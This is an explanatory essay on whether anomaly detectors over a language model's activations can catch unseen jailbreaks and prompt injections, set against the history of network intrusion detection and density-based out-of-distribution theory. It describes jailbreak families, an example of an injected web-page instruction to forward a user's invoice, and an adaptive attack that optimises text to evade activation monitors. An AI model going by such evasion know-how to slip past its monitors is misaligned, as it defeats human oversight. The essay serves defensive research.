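# Can anomaly detection on a model's internal representations catch new kinds of attack?

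## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Anomaly detection means describing what ordinary data look like and flagging whatever departs from that description. Researchers have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. They record what a model computes internally while it processes ordinary requests, and they treat a request that produces something different as a possible attack. The method needs no examples of attacks, so its advocates expect it to catch attacks that nobody has seen before.

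### Activations and attacks

A language model turns words into numbers and then turns numbers back into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the long lists of numbers in the middle activations. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector for every token, a list of fixed length that typically contains thousands of numbers.

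A detector needs a single vector per input, so its builder has to condense the model's many internal vectors into one. One way is to average over the tokens, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) does for its simplest detector. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typing errors disturb such detectors, instead keeps only the vector at the last token of the user's message. The resulting vector stands for the input from then on and is called its representation.

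Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon. A jailbreak is an input designed to make the model comply anyway. The attacker might wrap the request in a role-play, encode it, or translate it into a language that the refusal training barely covered. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) separates the harmful outcome from the mechanism used to obtain it, since one mechanism can produce many harmful outcomes. Attacks that share a mechanism form an attack family.

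*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking by the attacker's objective. A jailbreak gets forbidden content out of the model, while an injection takes over its task. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the page contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward the user's latest invoice to a stranger. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker controls something the model reads and never types into the chat. Forwarding an invoice is an ordinary office task, but here it is harmful because the instruction came from the attacker instead of the user.

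### Two kinds of detector

A supervised probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations from examples labelled harmless or harmful. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs to recognise requests for help with cyber-attacks. In the simplest version, training finds one weight for each number in the activation vector. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results, averages the sums over the tokens and compares that average with a threshold. Because the model already computes the activations, the probe adds very little computation. Google DeepMind has deployed such probes in Gemini.

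An anomaly detector also uses the model's internal representations, which take little extra compute to obtain, but it needs no harmful examples. Its builder collects a reference set of normal inputs and scores each new input by how far its representation lies from theirs. In the simplest design, the score is the distance from the reference set's average. Many papers call this an out-of-distribution detector, but the name may mislead. NIST's glossary defines out-of-distribution data as data collected at a different time from the training data, and possibly under different conditions. By that definition, harmless messages collected next month would be out-of-distribution too.

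If representations are points on a map, the probe's training data form two clusters, one of harmless inputs and one of known attacks. Training draws a boundary between them that extends into regions with no training points. If an unfamiliar kind of attack lands in one of those regions, which side of the boundary it falls on is more or less luck. The anomaly detector draws a boundary around the harmless cluster and flags everything outside it.

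### The argument and its two premises

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) give the fullest form of the argument in *Trust The Typical*. An attacker can get past a classifier by finding a kind of prompt that its training data lacked, so defenders must keep adding to their list of known attacks. A detector that describes safe use needs no such list because it makes no assumption about what attacks look like. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, argue similarly that for models that read images as well as text, what a detector learns from some attacks is not guaranteed to transfer to others.

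Some of these detectors rely more on harmful data than the argument suggests. Liang and colleagues train the first stage of their detector on a hundred pairs of safe and unsafe questions, and fit only the second stage to safe inputs alone. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, compare each input with a bank that includes known malicious prompts. Both teams withheld jailbreak techniques from their detectors but not harmful subject matter, so success on their tests shows that a detector can catch attacks without examples of the technique, but not whether it can catch an unfamiliar kind of harm.

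A detector that does not depend on known attacks can distinguish new attacks from harmless inputs only if the attacks produce unusual representations and most harmless inputs do not. Network intrusion detection relies on similar versions of both assumptions, which Gates and Taylor (2006) disputed in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*.

A prompt counts as a jailbreak because of what it gets a model to do, so it need not look unusual, and one well-known family of jailbreaks rewrites harmful requests as fluent, persuasive prose. Ganguly and colleagues are therefore too quick to treat the premise about attacks as true "by definition" on the ground that adversarial prompts must deviate from natural language. Fluent jailbreaks may still produce unusual activations, but this has to be tested. Liang and colleagues estimated, layer by layer, how strongly a model's activations marked an input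 as unsafe. Jailbreaks generally fell between plain unsafe questions and safe ones, which suggests that the disguise weakens the signal without erasing it. Those results are averages, however, and individual attacks may fall well inside the safe range. In Zhang and colleagues' account, a jailbreak's representation starts near those of malicious prompts and moves in among those of harmless ones at later layers. If so, a detector that reads only a late layer might miss the attack.

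To support the premise about harmless inputs, Ganguly and colleagues converted 10,000 safe texts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, into vectors of 1,024 numbers with a separate text-embedding model. They found the vectors packed into a thin shell around their average. But vectors with this many numbers tend to do this whatever the texts are about, as the theory the paper cites predicts. The texts also all came from one curated collection, which is much less varied than the traffic of a public chatbot.

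Combining the two distinctions gives four cases. The examples are only illustrations, because what counts as usual depends on the model and the reference set.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual representation** | A tenant asks for a shorter version of an email to a landlord | A fraudster asks for a "routine bank notice" that tells customers to confirm their passwords |
| **Unusual representation** | A knitter pastes forty rows of pattern abbreviations and asks where the mistake is | Someone asks for dangerous instructions and appends a long string of machine-generated gibberish |

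The detector handles the tenant and the gibberish correctly, but it misses the bank notice and falsely flags the knitting pattern. If the knitting pattern scores higher than the bank notice, moving the threshold cannot fix both errors, because any threshold low enough to flag the notice also flags the pattern. Adding knitting patterns to the reference set may well stop the false alarm, but adding more harmless examples usually won't make the bank notice stand out. The injected sentence about the invoice is the same kind of case as the bank notice, since people ask assistants to forward invoices every day.

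Harmless inputs can be unusual in subject as well as in form. Zhang and colleagues mention someone asking about baking a bomb-shaped cake and a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for.

### Measuring detection

Suppose a detector has given ten inputs the following (invented) scores, where higher means more unusual.

| Score | Input | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Dangerous request plus gibberish | Attack |
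| 9 | Knitting pattern | Harmless |
| 8 | Dangerous request in code | Attack |
| 7 | Dangerous request inside a role-play | Attack |
| 6 | Dangerous request in Zulu | Attack |
| 5 | Recipe question in Zulu | Harmless |
| 4 | Shopkeeper's question about shoplifting | Harmless |
| 3 | Scam disguised as a bank notice | Attack |
| 2 | Email to a landlord | Harmless |
| 1 | Question about the capital of Peru | Harmless |

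The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. With the threshold at 5.5, the detector flags four of the five attacks and one of the five harmless inputs, so its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 9.5 removes the false alarm but lowers the detection rate to 20%.

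AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Five attacks and five harmless inputs make 25 pairs. The gibberish outscores all five harmless inputs, the next three attacks outscore four each, and the bank notice outscores two. The attack therefore scores higher in 19 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.76.

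The false-alarm rate at 95% detection, often written FPR@95, is the share of harmless inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch at least 95% of attacks. Catching four of the five attacks here is only 80% detection, so the threshold has to drop below 3 to catch them all. The detector then also flags the knitting, the recipe and the shopkeeper, a false-alarm rate of 60%. Most of that is due to one ordinary-looking attack, the bank notice, without which the rate would be 20%.

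Finding the threshold for 95% detection requires the attacks' scores, which aren't available for attacks nobody has seen. In practice, a builder has to set the threshold using harmless inputs. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) give the rule in *Beyond AUROC*. Let s(x; R) be the score of input x given the reference set R, let C be a separate calibration set of harmless inputs, and let α be the false-alarm rate the builder will tolerate. The threshold τ is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores in C, and the detector flags x when s(x; R) > τ. With 200 calibration inputs and α at 5%, about ten of them score above the threshold. Changing R changes the scores and changing C moves the threshold, so either can alter which attacks the detector catches.

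Tehabsim and colleagues also found detectors with a high AUROC that missed most of an attack family at a strict threshold. A few harmless inputs with unusually high scores can cause this. Suppose five of 100 harmless inputs score very high, a fifth of the attacks score above all 100, and the rest score between those five and the other 95. The AUROC is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.96. But a false-alarm rate of 1% allows only one harmless input to be flagged, so the threshold falls among the five high scores and the detector catches only 20% of the attacks.

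### What "new attack" can mean

An attack can be new because it rewords a known technique, applies a known technique in a new setting, uses a new technique, or is designed to evade the detector. A detector's results on one of these kinds are not evidence of how well it would catch the others.

Rewording is the mildest form of novelty. Of the twelve attack families that Tehabsim and colleagues test, three use the same persuasive paraphrasing and differ in which model wrote the text. If a detector is tuned on two of these and does well on the third, it has handled new wording but not a new technique. Another family contained a single underlying request with varying suffixes, so the team built a replacement with 850 distinct requests. *Latent Undertow* reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.998 on prompts not used in training. Those prompts came from the same 29 datasets as the training prompts,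 so the study also runs a test that leaves one whole dataset out of training at a time.

A change of setting can be a change of language, prompt length or model. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did not generalise to long ones. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack source as a method applied to a particular model, so the same method used on another model is a different source. The line between a new setting and a new technique is partly a convention. Tehabsim and colleagues list translation into Zulu as its own family, but it could equally be called an old request in a new language.

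The proper way to check a detector against new techniques is a held-out family test, in which the builder keeps one attack family out of every stage of making the detector, including the choice of layer and score. Otherwise, a builder can fit an anomaly detector to harmless inputs alone and still pick the layer that works best on familiar attacks. Good performance on one held-out family also doesn't guarantee good performance on another. Liang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect, which compares a prompt's activations with a direction associated with refusal, on the image-reading model LLaVA. Its AUROC was 0.998 for an attack called HADES and 0.453, worse than guessing, for one called MML. Even a held-out family is a published technique that the builder already knows about, so it is new only to the detector.

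An attacker who knows the detector can search for inputs it misses. Zhang and colleagues simulate an attacker with full access to the model and the detector. They search for text that minimises (1 − λ) × L_adv + λ × L_evasion, where L_adv falls as the model becomes more likely to comply, L_evasion falls as the input looks more harmless to the detector, and λ sets the balance between the two. This attack reduced HiddenDetect's detection rate to nearly zero, and 78% of attempts on one model and 90% on another jailbroke the model undetected. The team's own detector kept a detection rate of 85% under an attack tailored to it. That figure is an upper bound on its robustness, because a better search could only lower it. Kramár and colleagues made progress on long prompts, but report that the same techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

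## What network intrusion detection learned from the same idea

Since the 1980s, security researchers have tried to catch unknown attacks by modelling normal activity, first on single computers and then on networks. Dorothy Denning of SRI International set out the idea in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her system would use a computer's logs to profile each user's normal behaviour. She reasoned that anyone exploiting a weakness in the computer would have to use the computer abnormally. An intruder guessing passwords, for example, would cause an unusual number of failed logins.

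### Profiles and signatures

One of Denning's tests closely resembles the simplest anomaly score for activations. It takes the mean and standard deviation of some quantity, such as a user's failed logins per day, and flags any value more than d standard deviations from the mean. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 1/d² of values are that far from the mean, whatever their distribution, so with d at 4 the test flags no more than one normal day in sixteen. This guarantee assumes that normal behaviour stays the same. It limits false alarms but not missed attacks, because an attack can fall at any distance from the mean.

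*IDES* (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1988) describes a working prototype from SRI that learns profiles of how users and remote machines usually behave and keeps updating them. The updates let a profile follow someone whose job changes, but a patient intruder could also use them to shift the profile gradually.

Programs behave more regularly than people. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, recorded the requests that common UNIX programs make to the operating system, such as to open a file. They found that short sequences of these requests distinguished normal from abnormal operation well. To collect normal sequences, they ran each program in as many legitimate ways as they could and traced programs while people were using them.

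The rival method, misuse detection, compares activity with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Snort, an open-source tool that can look for web requests containing the location of a server's password file. A precise signature raises few false alarms and identifies the attack for the analyst, but it can't match an attack that nobody has described.

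### Old and new attacks in the DARPA evaluations

In 1998 DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored the first large comparison of intrusion detectors, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes how they simulated a small Air Force base on a closed network, using software to imitate hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail and browsing the web. Six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of this traffic with labelled attacks. The groups then ran their systems on two more weeks of unlabelled traffic containing 120 attacks, some of types absent from the training data.

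At ten false alarms a day, the best systems caught between 63% and 93% of the old attacks, depending on the category. They caught fewer than 25% of the new attacks in two categories, those that crash or overload a machine and those that let an outsider into one. In the other two categories, scanning a network for weak points and seizing administrator rights from an ordinary account, they did about as well on new attacks as on old ones. Many of the new ways of seizing administrator rights exploited a different bug but still ended with the attacker typing commands as administrator, which the detectors had learned to recognise.

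Lincoln Laboratory also wrote four attacks especially for the test, and the three best general-purpose systems missed all of them. In one, a compromised machine visited what looked like an ordinary web server once a day and received the attacker's commands in the server's replies. Like the scam disguised as a bank notice, this attack worked through activity that looked routine.

Most of the entrants relied on rules or labelled attacks, so these figures mainly show how badly knowledge of old attacks transfers to new ones. The one anomaly detector learned the normal sequences of logged operations for particular programs on a Solaris machine. It caught all 22 attempts to seize administrator rights on that machine, with slightly more than ten false alarms a day. Two rule-based systems caught 17 (77%) and 20 (91%) of the same attacks with less than one false alarm a day. The task suited the anomaly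 detector, because seizing administrator rights often means forcing a program to do something it never normally does.

The second round, in 1999, concentrated on new attacks. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues (2000), in *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, compared 18 systems on 58 types of attack. At no more than ten false alarms a day, the best systems in each category detected an average of 72% of old attacks and 19% of new ones. Ten of the 58 types went completely undetected by every system. The limit on false alarms didn't lower the detection rates of most systems, which had already reached their best rate within it, but some anomaly detectors needed more false alarms to reach theirs.

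Some misses had little to do with whether a system used signatures or profiles. In one attack, the intruder asked the network's name server for a list of the network's machines. Many systems missed this because they ignored name-server traffic or examined it too superficially. An anomaly detector has the same limitation, since it can detect departures from normal only in what it measures.

### When the simulation does the detecting

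False alarms come from background traffic. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh objected that Lincoln Laboratory had never shown that its artificial background traffic would set off detectors as often as real traffic would. Real networks carry plenty of legitimate data that looks odd. For instance, badly written software can send sudden floods of packets (the small units in which networks carry data) that look just like an attack. McHugh found no sign that the simulation included such traffic.

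The simulated base also had very little network traffic. On the four training days that McHugh examined, it carried between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while a single building at Portland State University with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. McHugh expected false alarms to rise in proportion to traffic for a given mix of traffic. If they do, ten a day on the simulated base would become roughly a hundred or more in that building.

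McHugh also objected that Lincoln Laboratory labelled attacks by what the attacker was trying to do, although a detector's only input is traffic. Someone who probes a machine may be preparing a break-in or checking whether a service is available. It may be impossible to tell which from the traffic until that person does something more obviously hostile.

The laboratory accepted part of the criticism. Lippmann and colleagues warned that their false-alarm rates might not represent those at any real site, but argued that their finding about missed attacks depended much less on the simulation. They could usually trace a miss to something the system didn't examine or to a rule that didn't generalise. This is a fair defence of their finding about misses, but the simulation could still explain the successful detections.

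In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) built a detector they believed couldn't work. It looked at one byte, a number from 0 to 255, in the packet that opens each incoming connection. It recorded which values occurred during training, then raised an alarm at any other value, at most once a minute. They tested it on the evaluation's simulated traffic, which contained 177 attacks, then repeated the test with real traffic from a university server mixed into both the training and test data.

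| Byte examined | Simulated traffic: attacks caught / false alarms | With real traffic mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Third byte of the sender's address | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| First byte of the sender's address | 64 / 41 | 4 / 0 |
| Time-to-live counter | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| High byte of the window size | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |

This detector caught 79 of 177 attacks, or 45%, which would have put it among the leaders in 1999, when the top four systems caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to find. It did well because the simulated training traffic contained only 29 outside addresses, so an unfamiliar address usually meant an attacker. The real traffic contained 24,924 outside addresses, and 45% of them appeared in only one connection, because new visitors are normal on a public web server. With real traffic mixed in, the detector raised no alarms on the third byte of the address,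 presumably because real visitors had already used every possible value of that byte.

In the simulation, hostile packets also differed from background traffic in their time-to-live counter, which drops by one each time a router passes a packet on. They arrived with a value one lower. Mahoney and Chan believe this happened because the laboratory generated the two kinds of traffic on different physical machines. A detector that relied on the counter would have been picking up a difference in laboratory equipment. Prompt benchmarks can contain similar accidental differences between attacks and normal prompts.

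The real traffic came from a single university server, so the exact figures would differ elsewhere. More generally, the number of distinct values levelled off in the simulation but kept growing in the real traffic, where more than half of the addresses appeared only in the second half of the data. Collecting normal examples for longer would have helped, but it would never have produced a complete list of normal values.

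Mahoney and Chan's own detectors allow for this by giving new values less weight in fields where they are common. They score a new value as t × n / r, where t is the time since the last new value, n is the number of training observations and r is the number of distinct values among them. If C follows the sequence AABBB, it scores 3 × 5 / 2 = 7.5, because the last new value, the first B, came three steps earlier. A field that keeps producing new values has a large r and a small t, so another new value there scores low, even when it is the only visible sign of an attack.

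### Sommer and Paxson's argument

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so much research on anomaly detection had led to so little practical use. By then machine learning was used to recommend products, filter spam and read printed text, yet almost every network detector in operation still looked for known attacks. They argued that intrusion detection differs from those tasks in several ways that better learning algorithms would not change.

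They argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its examples than things unlike them. A shop's recommendation system looks for products that customers tend to buy together, and a spam filter learns from many examples of spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector has only normal examples, so it has to assume that they cover everything normal, which is the "closed world" of the paper's title. According to Stanford University lecture slides on the paper, an outlier detector needs a perfect model of normal, while a classifier has to be good enough to separate two classes.

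"Perfect" is too strong, since a detector with some gaps in its model can still be useful if its false alarms take little effort to handle. But Sommer and Paxson were right that the gaps matter more here than in ordinary classification. They concluded that machine learning is better suited to finding variants of known attacks. That may be so, but it doesn't solve the problem of catching the attacks that the DARPA entrants missed.

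How many gaps a detector can have and still be useful depends on how much harm its errors do. A poor product recommendation does a shop little harm, and a missed spam message is a nuisance, although losing an important email is worse. A missed intrusion can do almost unlimited damage, and each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. In the report on the 1998 evaluation, Lippmann and colleagues judged a system almost unusable once it raised hundreds of false alarms a day, because analysts could no longer trust its alarms. They also mention a government system that searched for suspicious keywords. It would have raised more than 3,000 false alarms a day to catch about 5% of attacks, so crude signatures can be just as bad. Stefan Axelsson had shown in his work on base rates that even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare.

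Even when a detector correctly flags something unusual, the analyst has to work out what it means. The Stanford University slides give two possible explanations for a user's login failing 10,000 times: someone is trying to guess the password, or the user has changed it and forgotten to update a script that logs in automatically. The count is the same in both cases, so a more accurate model of normal logins wouldn't help the analyst tell them apart. An analyst who learns only that a machine's web traffic "did not match profile" has little to act on. The right response also depends on local rules, since one organisation may forbid what another allows.

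Network traffic also varies so much that normal activity is hard to define. Even basic quantities such as total volume, connection length and the mix of applications fluctuate widely, with large bursts. Averaging over hours or days reduces this variation, but it can also hide a short attack.

Evaluation is difficult for related reasons. Real traffic contains private data, so organisations rarely share it. Anonymising it can remove details a detector needs, and simulating it risks the problems that Mahoney and Chan found. Researchers also struggle to obtain training traffic they know is free of attacks. Attackers have reason to mislead the detector, either by changing what it learns or by making an attack look normal.

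Sommer and Paxson wanted researchers to keep working on anomaly detection, but to begin with a specific threat: what kind of network they are defending, how much harm a missed attack would do and how skilled the attackers are. Researchers should then choose features that they have reason to expect such attacks to change. One detector in the slides measures the length and characters of the values sent to a web application. An attack that overflows a program's memory has to send a long value, and an attack that climbs through a server's folders uses many dots and slashes. The slides contrast this with a detector that looks for unusual byte frequencies in packets, and raise the question of why attacks would have them.

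To limit the harm from errors, Sommer and Paxson suggested narrowing the detector's task, filtering its alarms before analysts see them, and giving analysts information that helps them check the rest faster. They also wanted evaluations to explain which attacks a detector catches and why. The one-byte detector would not have met that standard, whatever its score. They thought machine learning was sometimes best used to find a helpful feature that an ordinary rule could then check.

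This is sensible advice, but following it means giving up part of the original claim. Someone who chooses features because a certain type of attack affects them is already using knowledge of attacks. The resulting detector may well catch new examples of that type, but there is much less reason to expect it to catch other types.

### Where anomaly detection found a use

More than a decade later, Dietz, Mühlhauser and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Missing Link in Network Intrusion Detection* that detectors in use were still largely signature-based and that companies had been slow to adopt machine learning. They put much of the blame on researchers who neglect the people who would use their systems. They sketched several typical users, based on interviews about the German business customers of a company that sells network-monitoring tools. One is a support worker who handles the tickets that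 alarms open and keeps cheat sheets of known problems and their solutions. Those cheat sheets would have no entry for a truly new attack.

Rimmer and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that detectors need to cope with unseen attacks because attackers keep changing their methods. One of their examples is Zeek, an open-source monitoring tool that can compare how an application is used with a profile of harmless use. This has worked against attacks that slip database commands or scripts into web requests, because those requests contain unusual characters. The profile works for much the same reason as the web-application profile that Sommer and Paxson favoured. Legitimate values are simple, and the attack has to include something they lack.

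Encryption has made this kind of inspection harder because a detector often can't read a packet's contents. It can still use summaries of who communicated with whom, for how long, and how much data they exchanged. An intruder who steals files can disguise the break-in in many ways but still has to send the files out of the network. Rimmer and colleagues point out that the summaries may reveal this transfer even if the break-in went unnoticed.

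Anomaly detection has worked best where normal behaviour is narrow, as with a single program or the values a web form accepts. This suggests it should work better for an assistant that only tracks parcels than for a general chatbot.

### What carries over to language models

A packet's time-to-live counter gives no information about whether its sender means harm. A language model's activations are more informative because they encode much of the text's meaning. Liang and colleagues, for instance, used them to estimate how unsafe a request looked. A detector of unusual activations may therefore come closer to detecting harm than a detector of unusual packets.

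But a detector that measures only distance from the average may lose much of this advantage, since it can give an unusual knitting pattern the same score as an unusual weapons request. Knowing what an instruction means also isn't enough to tell who is entitled to give it, which is the difficulty with the injected invoice request.

| Lesson from network security | Does it carry over to language models? |
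|---|---|
| Unusual activity is often harmless | Yes. People send chatbots many strange but innocent requests. |
| Normal activity keeps producing new values | Yes, and perhaps more so, because users can ask a general chatbot about anything. |
| Differences in how test data were made can do the detecting | Yes, if harmless and harmful prompts come from different sources. |
| A detector misses what it doesn't measure | Yes. The model's operator can record every activation, but the detector usually reads only a few of them. |
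| Narrow tasks suit anomaly detection best | Probably, although an attack can still resemble the assistant's normal work. |
| An alarm is hard to interpret | Less so for chat, where a reviewer can read the prompt, but the score still doesn't explain what is wrong with it. |
| The measured features reveal little about harm | Perhaps not, because activations encode meaning. The score has to make use of it. |

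## Deciding what counts as normal for open-ended input

Nobody can collect an example of every normal prompt, so anyone building an anomaly detector for a general chatbot has to choose a sample of prompts to stand for the rest. They then have to choose a representation and a rule for measuring how far a new prompt lies from that sample. The representation and the rule can determine which prompts count as unusual.

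### Where the normal examples come from

The easiest source is a curated instruction set, a public collection of requests that researchers assembled to train chatbots. Examples include Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. Researchers can inspect and filter such a set, so it should contain few attacks. It also contains little of the messy input that real users write, such as the ambiguous requests and mid-message changes of language that *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) mentions in real chat logs. A detector fitted to curated prompts may therefore flag ordinary users' prompts as anomalies. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on Dolly often produced more false alarms than intended on real users' prompts.

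An alternative is to use real traffic. *WildChat* (2024) contains a million ChatGPT conversations collected from consenting users. But people who contribute to a public log may differ from a company's customers. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) counts 68 languages in WildChat but warns that most of the dataset's users were comfortable with technical interfaces, and *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) describes the data as predominantly English. The data may therefore contain too few harmless prompts in most other languages for a detector to learn that they are normal.

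Real traffic also contains attacks. Many of the jailbreak prompts in *WildChat* are exact copies of ones circulating online. A builder can search for those and delete them, but an attack that nobody has recognised may stay in the reference set, and the detector then learns to treat it as normal. Cleaning the data also requires deciding what counts as harmful. Sexual content made up 89% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool marked as toxic, and operators disagree about whether such messages are abuse or ordinary use.

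Users' input is easier to predict when a model serves a single application. People who open a parcel-tracking assistant usually ask about a parcel, so a few thousand examples can cover most of what they want. False alarms also do less damage, because a company loses little if its parcel assistant refuses an unrelated request. Ganguly and colleagues report that nearly every method, including some that failed elsewhere, almost perfectly separated maths problems, which served as the normal data, from material on philosophy, literature and cooking.

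That result shows only that detectors can recognise a change of subject. An attacker could stay on subject by writing a harmful request as a maths problem, or by asking the parcel assistant to redirect somebody else's parcel. A reference set for one application also goes out of date. After a change in import rules, the first customs questions about it would be harmless but absent from the reference set.

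A single user's history gives an even narrower baseline, like the profiles the IDES prototype kept of computer users in the 1980s. WildChat includes hashed IP addresses, so researchers can follow what appears to be the same person across conversations. But a new user has no history, and an established user's interests may change suddenly after a diagnosis or a new job. Requests for scam letters would also look normal from someone who has always made them.

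The baseline can instead be the current task. This helps with the injected invoice request, because forwarding an invoice is odd for an assistant that is summarising a web page. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) compares a suspect prompt with a clean counterpart and treats a large difference in meaning as a sign of injection. It reports more than 93% accuracy with a false-alarm rate below 3%. But an email from a stranger arrives without a clean counterpart, so a deployed system would need a substitute.

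*PIShield* (2025) relies on the simpler expectation that material a model should treat as data won't contain instructions. It trains a linear classifier on the model's activations to recognise instructions, which makes it a supervised probe rather than an anomaly detector. The expectation often fails because legitimate emails commonly contain instructions such as "please reply by Friday".

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by controlling the detector's training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues wanted to test monitors on failures that developers had not foreseen, but struggled to find any for off-the-shelf models already trained on vast safety datasets. So they trained their own monitors on a restricted dataset and tested them on seven sets of failures from outside it. This gives "outside the normal data" a precise meaning in an experiment, but the operator of a public chatbot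 can't restrict what its users ask.

### Improbable does not mean anomalous

A builder could use a set of normal examples to estimate how probable each new input would be if it came from the same source, then flag the improbable ones. For continuous data such as activations, the builder would estimate probability density, the probability per unit of space around a point. Researchers have tested this approach extensively on images, and it can fail badly.

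In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a model called Glow to estimate the density of images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on new CIFAR-10 photographs and on photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each pixel value, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The new CIFAR-10 photographs took 3.46 bits and the house numbers took 2.39, so Glow assigned a higher likelihood to the kind of image it had not been trained on.

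Each image consists of 3,072 values, so the unfamiliar house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits per image to encode than the familiar animals and vehicles. A detector that flagged the least likely images would have flagged the wrong collection. The team found the same reversal when they trained Glow on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, and again with two other kinds of generative model. The reversal did not occur when a model was trained on house numbers and tested on the animals and vehicles. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), it is most common when the unfamiliar data are "simpler" than the training data. If the same is true of text, a model could assign a higher probability to a bland scam disguised as a bank notice than to an ordinary user's rambling question.

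Part of the explanation is that the most probable single outcome may be very unlike the typical ones. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails. But about 17 trillion different sequences have ten tails, so the number of tails is nearly always close to ten, and 100 heads comes up about once in 38,000 attempts.

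The typical set contains the outcomes whose log-probability is close to the average, and nearly all observed outcomes fall in it. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed flagging data whose log-probability is too far from that average in either direction. This caught the foreign images in several of the cases where the earlier approach had failed.

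Neither approach takes into account where the foreign data would come from. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, illustrate this with two bell curves of equal width, one for ordinary data centred on 0 and one for foreign data centred on 2. A perfect model of the ordinary data gives the points −3 and 3 the same low density, so a detector based on that density must give them the same score. But 3 is about 55 times as likely under the foreign curve as under the ordinary one, while −3 is about 3,000 times less likely, so anyone who knew both curves would flag 3 and accept −3.

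By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is foreign depend on p(x | foreign) / p(x | ordinary). A model of ordinary data supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues show that the best detector in their example uses a badly wrong model of the ordinary data, with its centre moved as far as possible from the foreign data. Choosing that model requires knowing on which side of the ordinary data the foreign data lie.

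### How the representation decides what is rare

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) found in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a detector with the exact density of normal data can give opposite results for the same inputs, depending on how those inputs are represented.

Their argument can be made in one dimension. Let u be the share of a chatbot's length limit that a prompt leaves unused, treated as a continuous number between 0 and 1. Suppose most prompts are short, and the density of u is 2u. A short prompt with u = 0.9 then has a density of 1.8 and a long one with u = 0.1 has a density of 0.2, so the long prompt looks nine times rarer.

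We can replace u with its cumulative distribution, which is the share of prompts that leave no more space than a given prompt. This share, which here is u², is the prompt's percentile rank. Each percentile contains 1% of prompts, so the density is 1 everywhere and no prompt is rarer than any other on this scale.

In general, if z = f(u), the density of z is the density of u divided by |f′(u)|. Here the density of u is 2u, so f(u) = u² gives 2u / 2u = 1, while f(u) = u³ gives 2u / 3u² = 2 / (3u), which reverses the original ranking.

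| Number recorded for each prompt | Density of the short prompt | Density of the long prompt | Which looks rarer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1.8 | 0.2 | The long prompt |
| u² | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| u³ | 0.74 | 6.67 | The short prompt |

All three versions hold the same information, because anyone can recover u by taking a root. The transformation only changes how closely the prompts are packed, which is what density measures. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a similar transformation exists in any number of dimensions, and that a suitable one can give the inputs almost any ranking. The typicality test doesn't help, because once the density is the same everywhere, every point has exactly the average log-density and passes.

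The distances between a neural network's activations result from training it for another task, such as predicting text, and aren't designed for anomaly detection. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distances between its internal features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the classifier had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats. In a larger experiment, the features that best detected one foreign dataset made detection worse on others, so a builder who doesn't know what the foreign data look like can't tell which features to keep.

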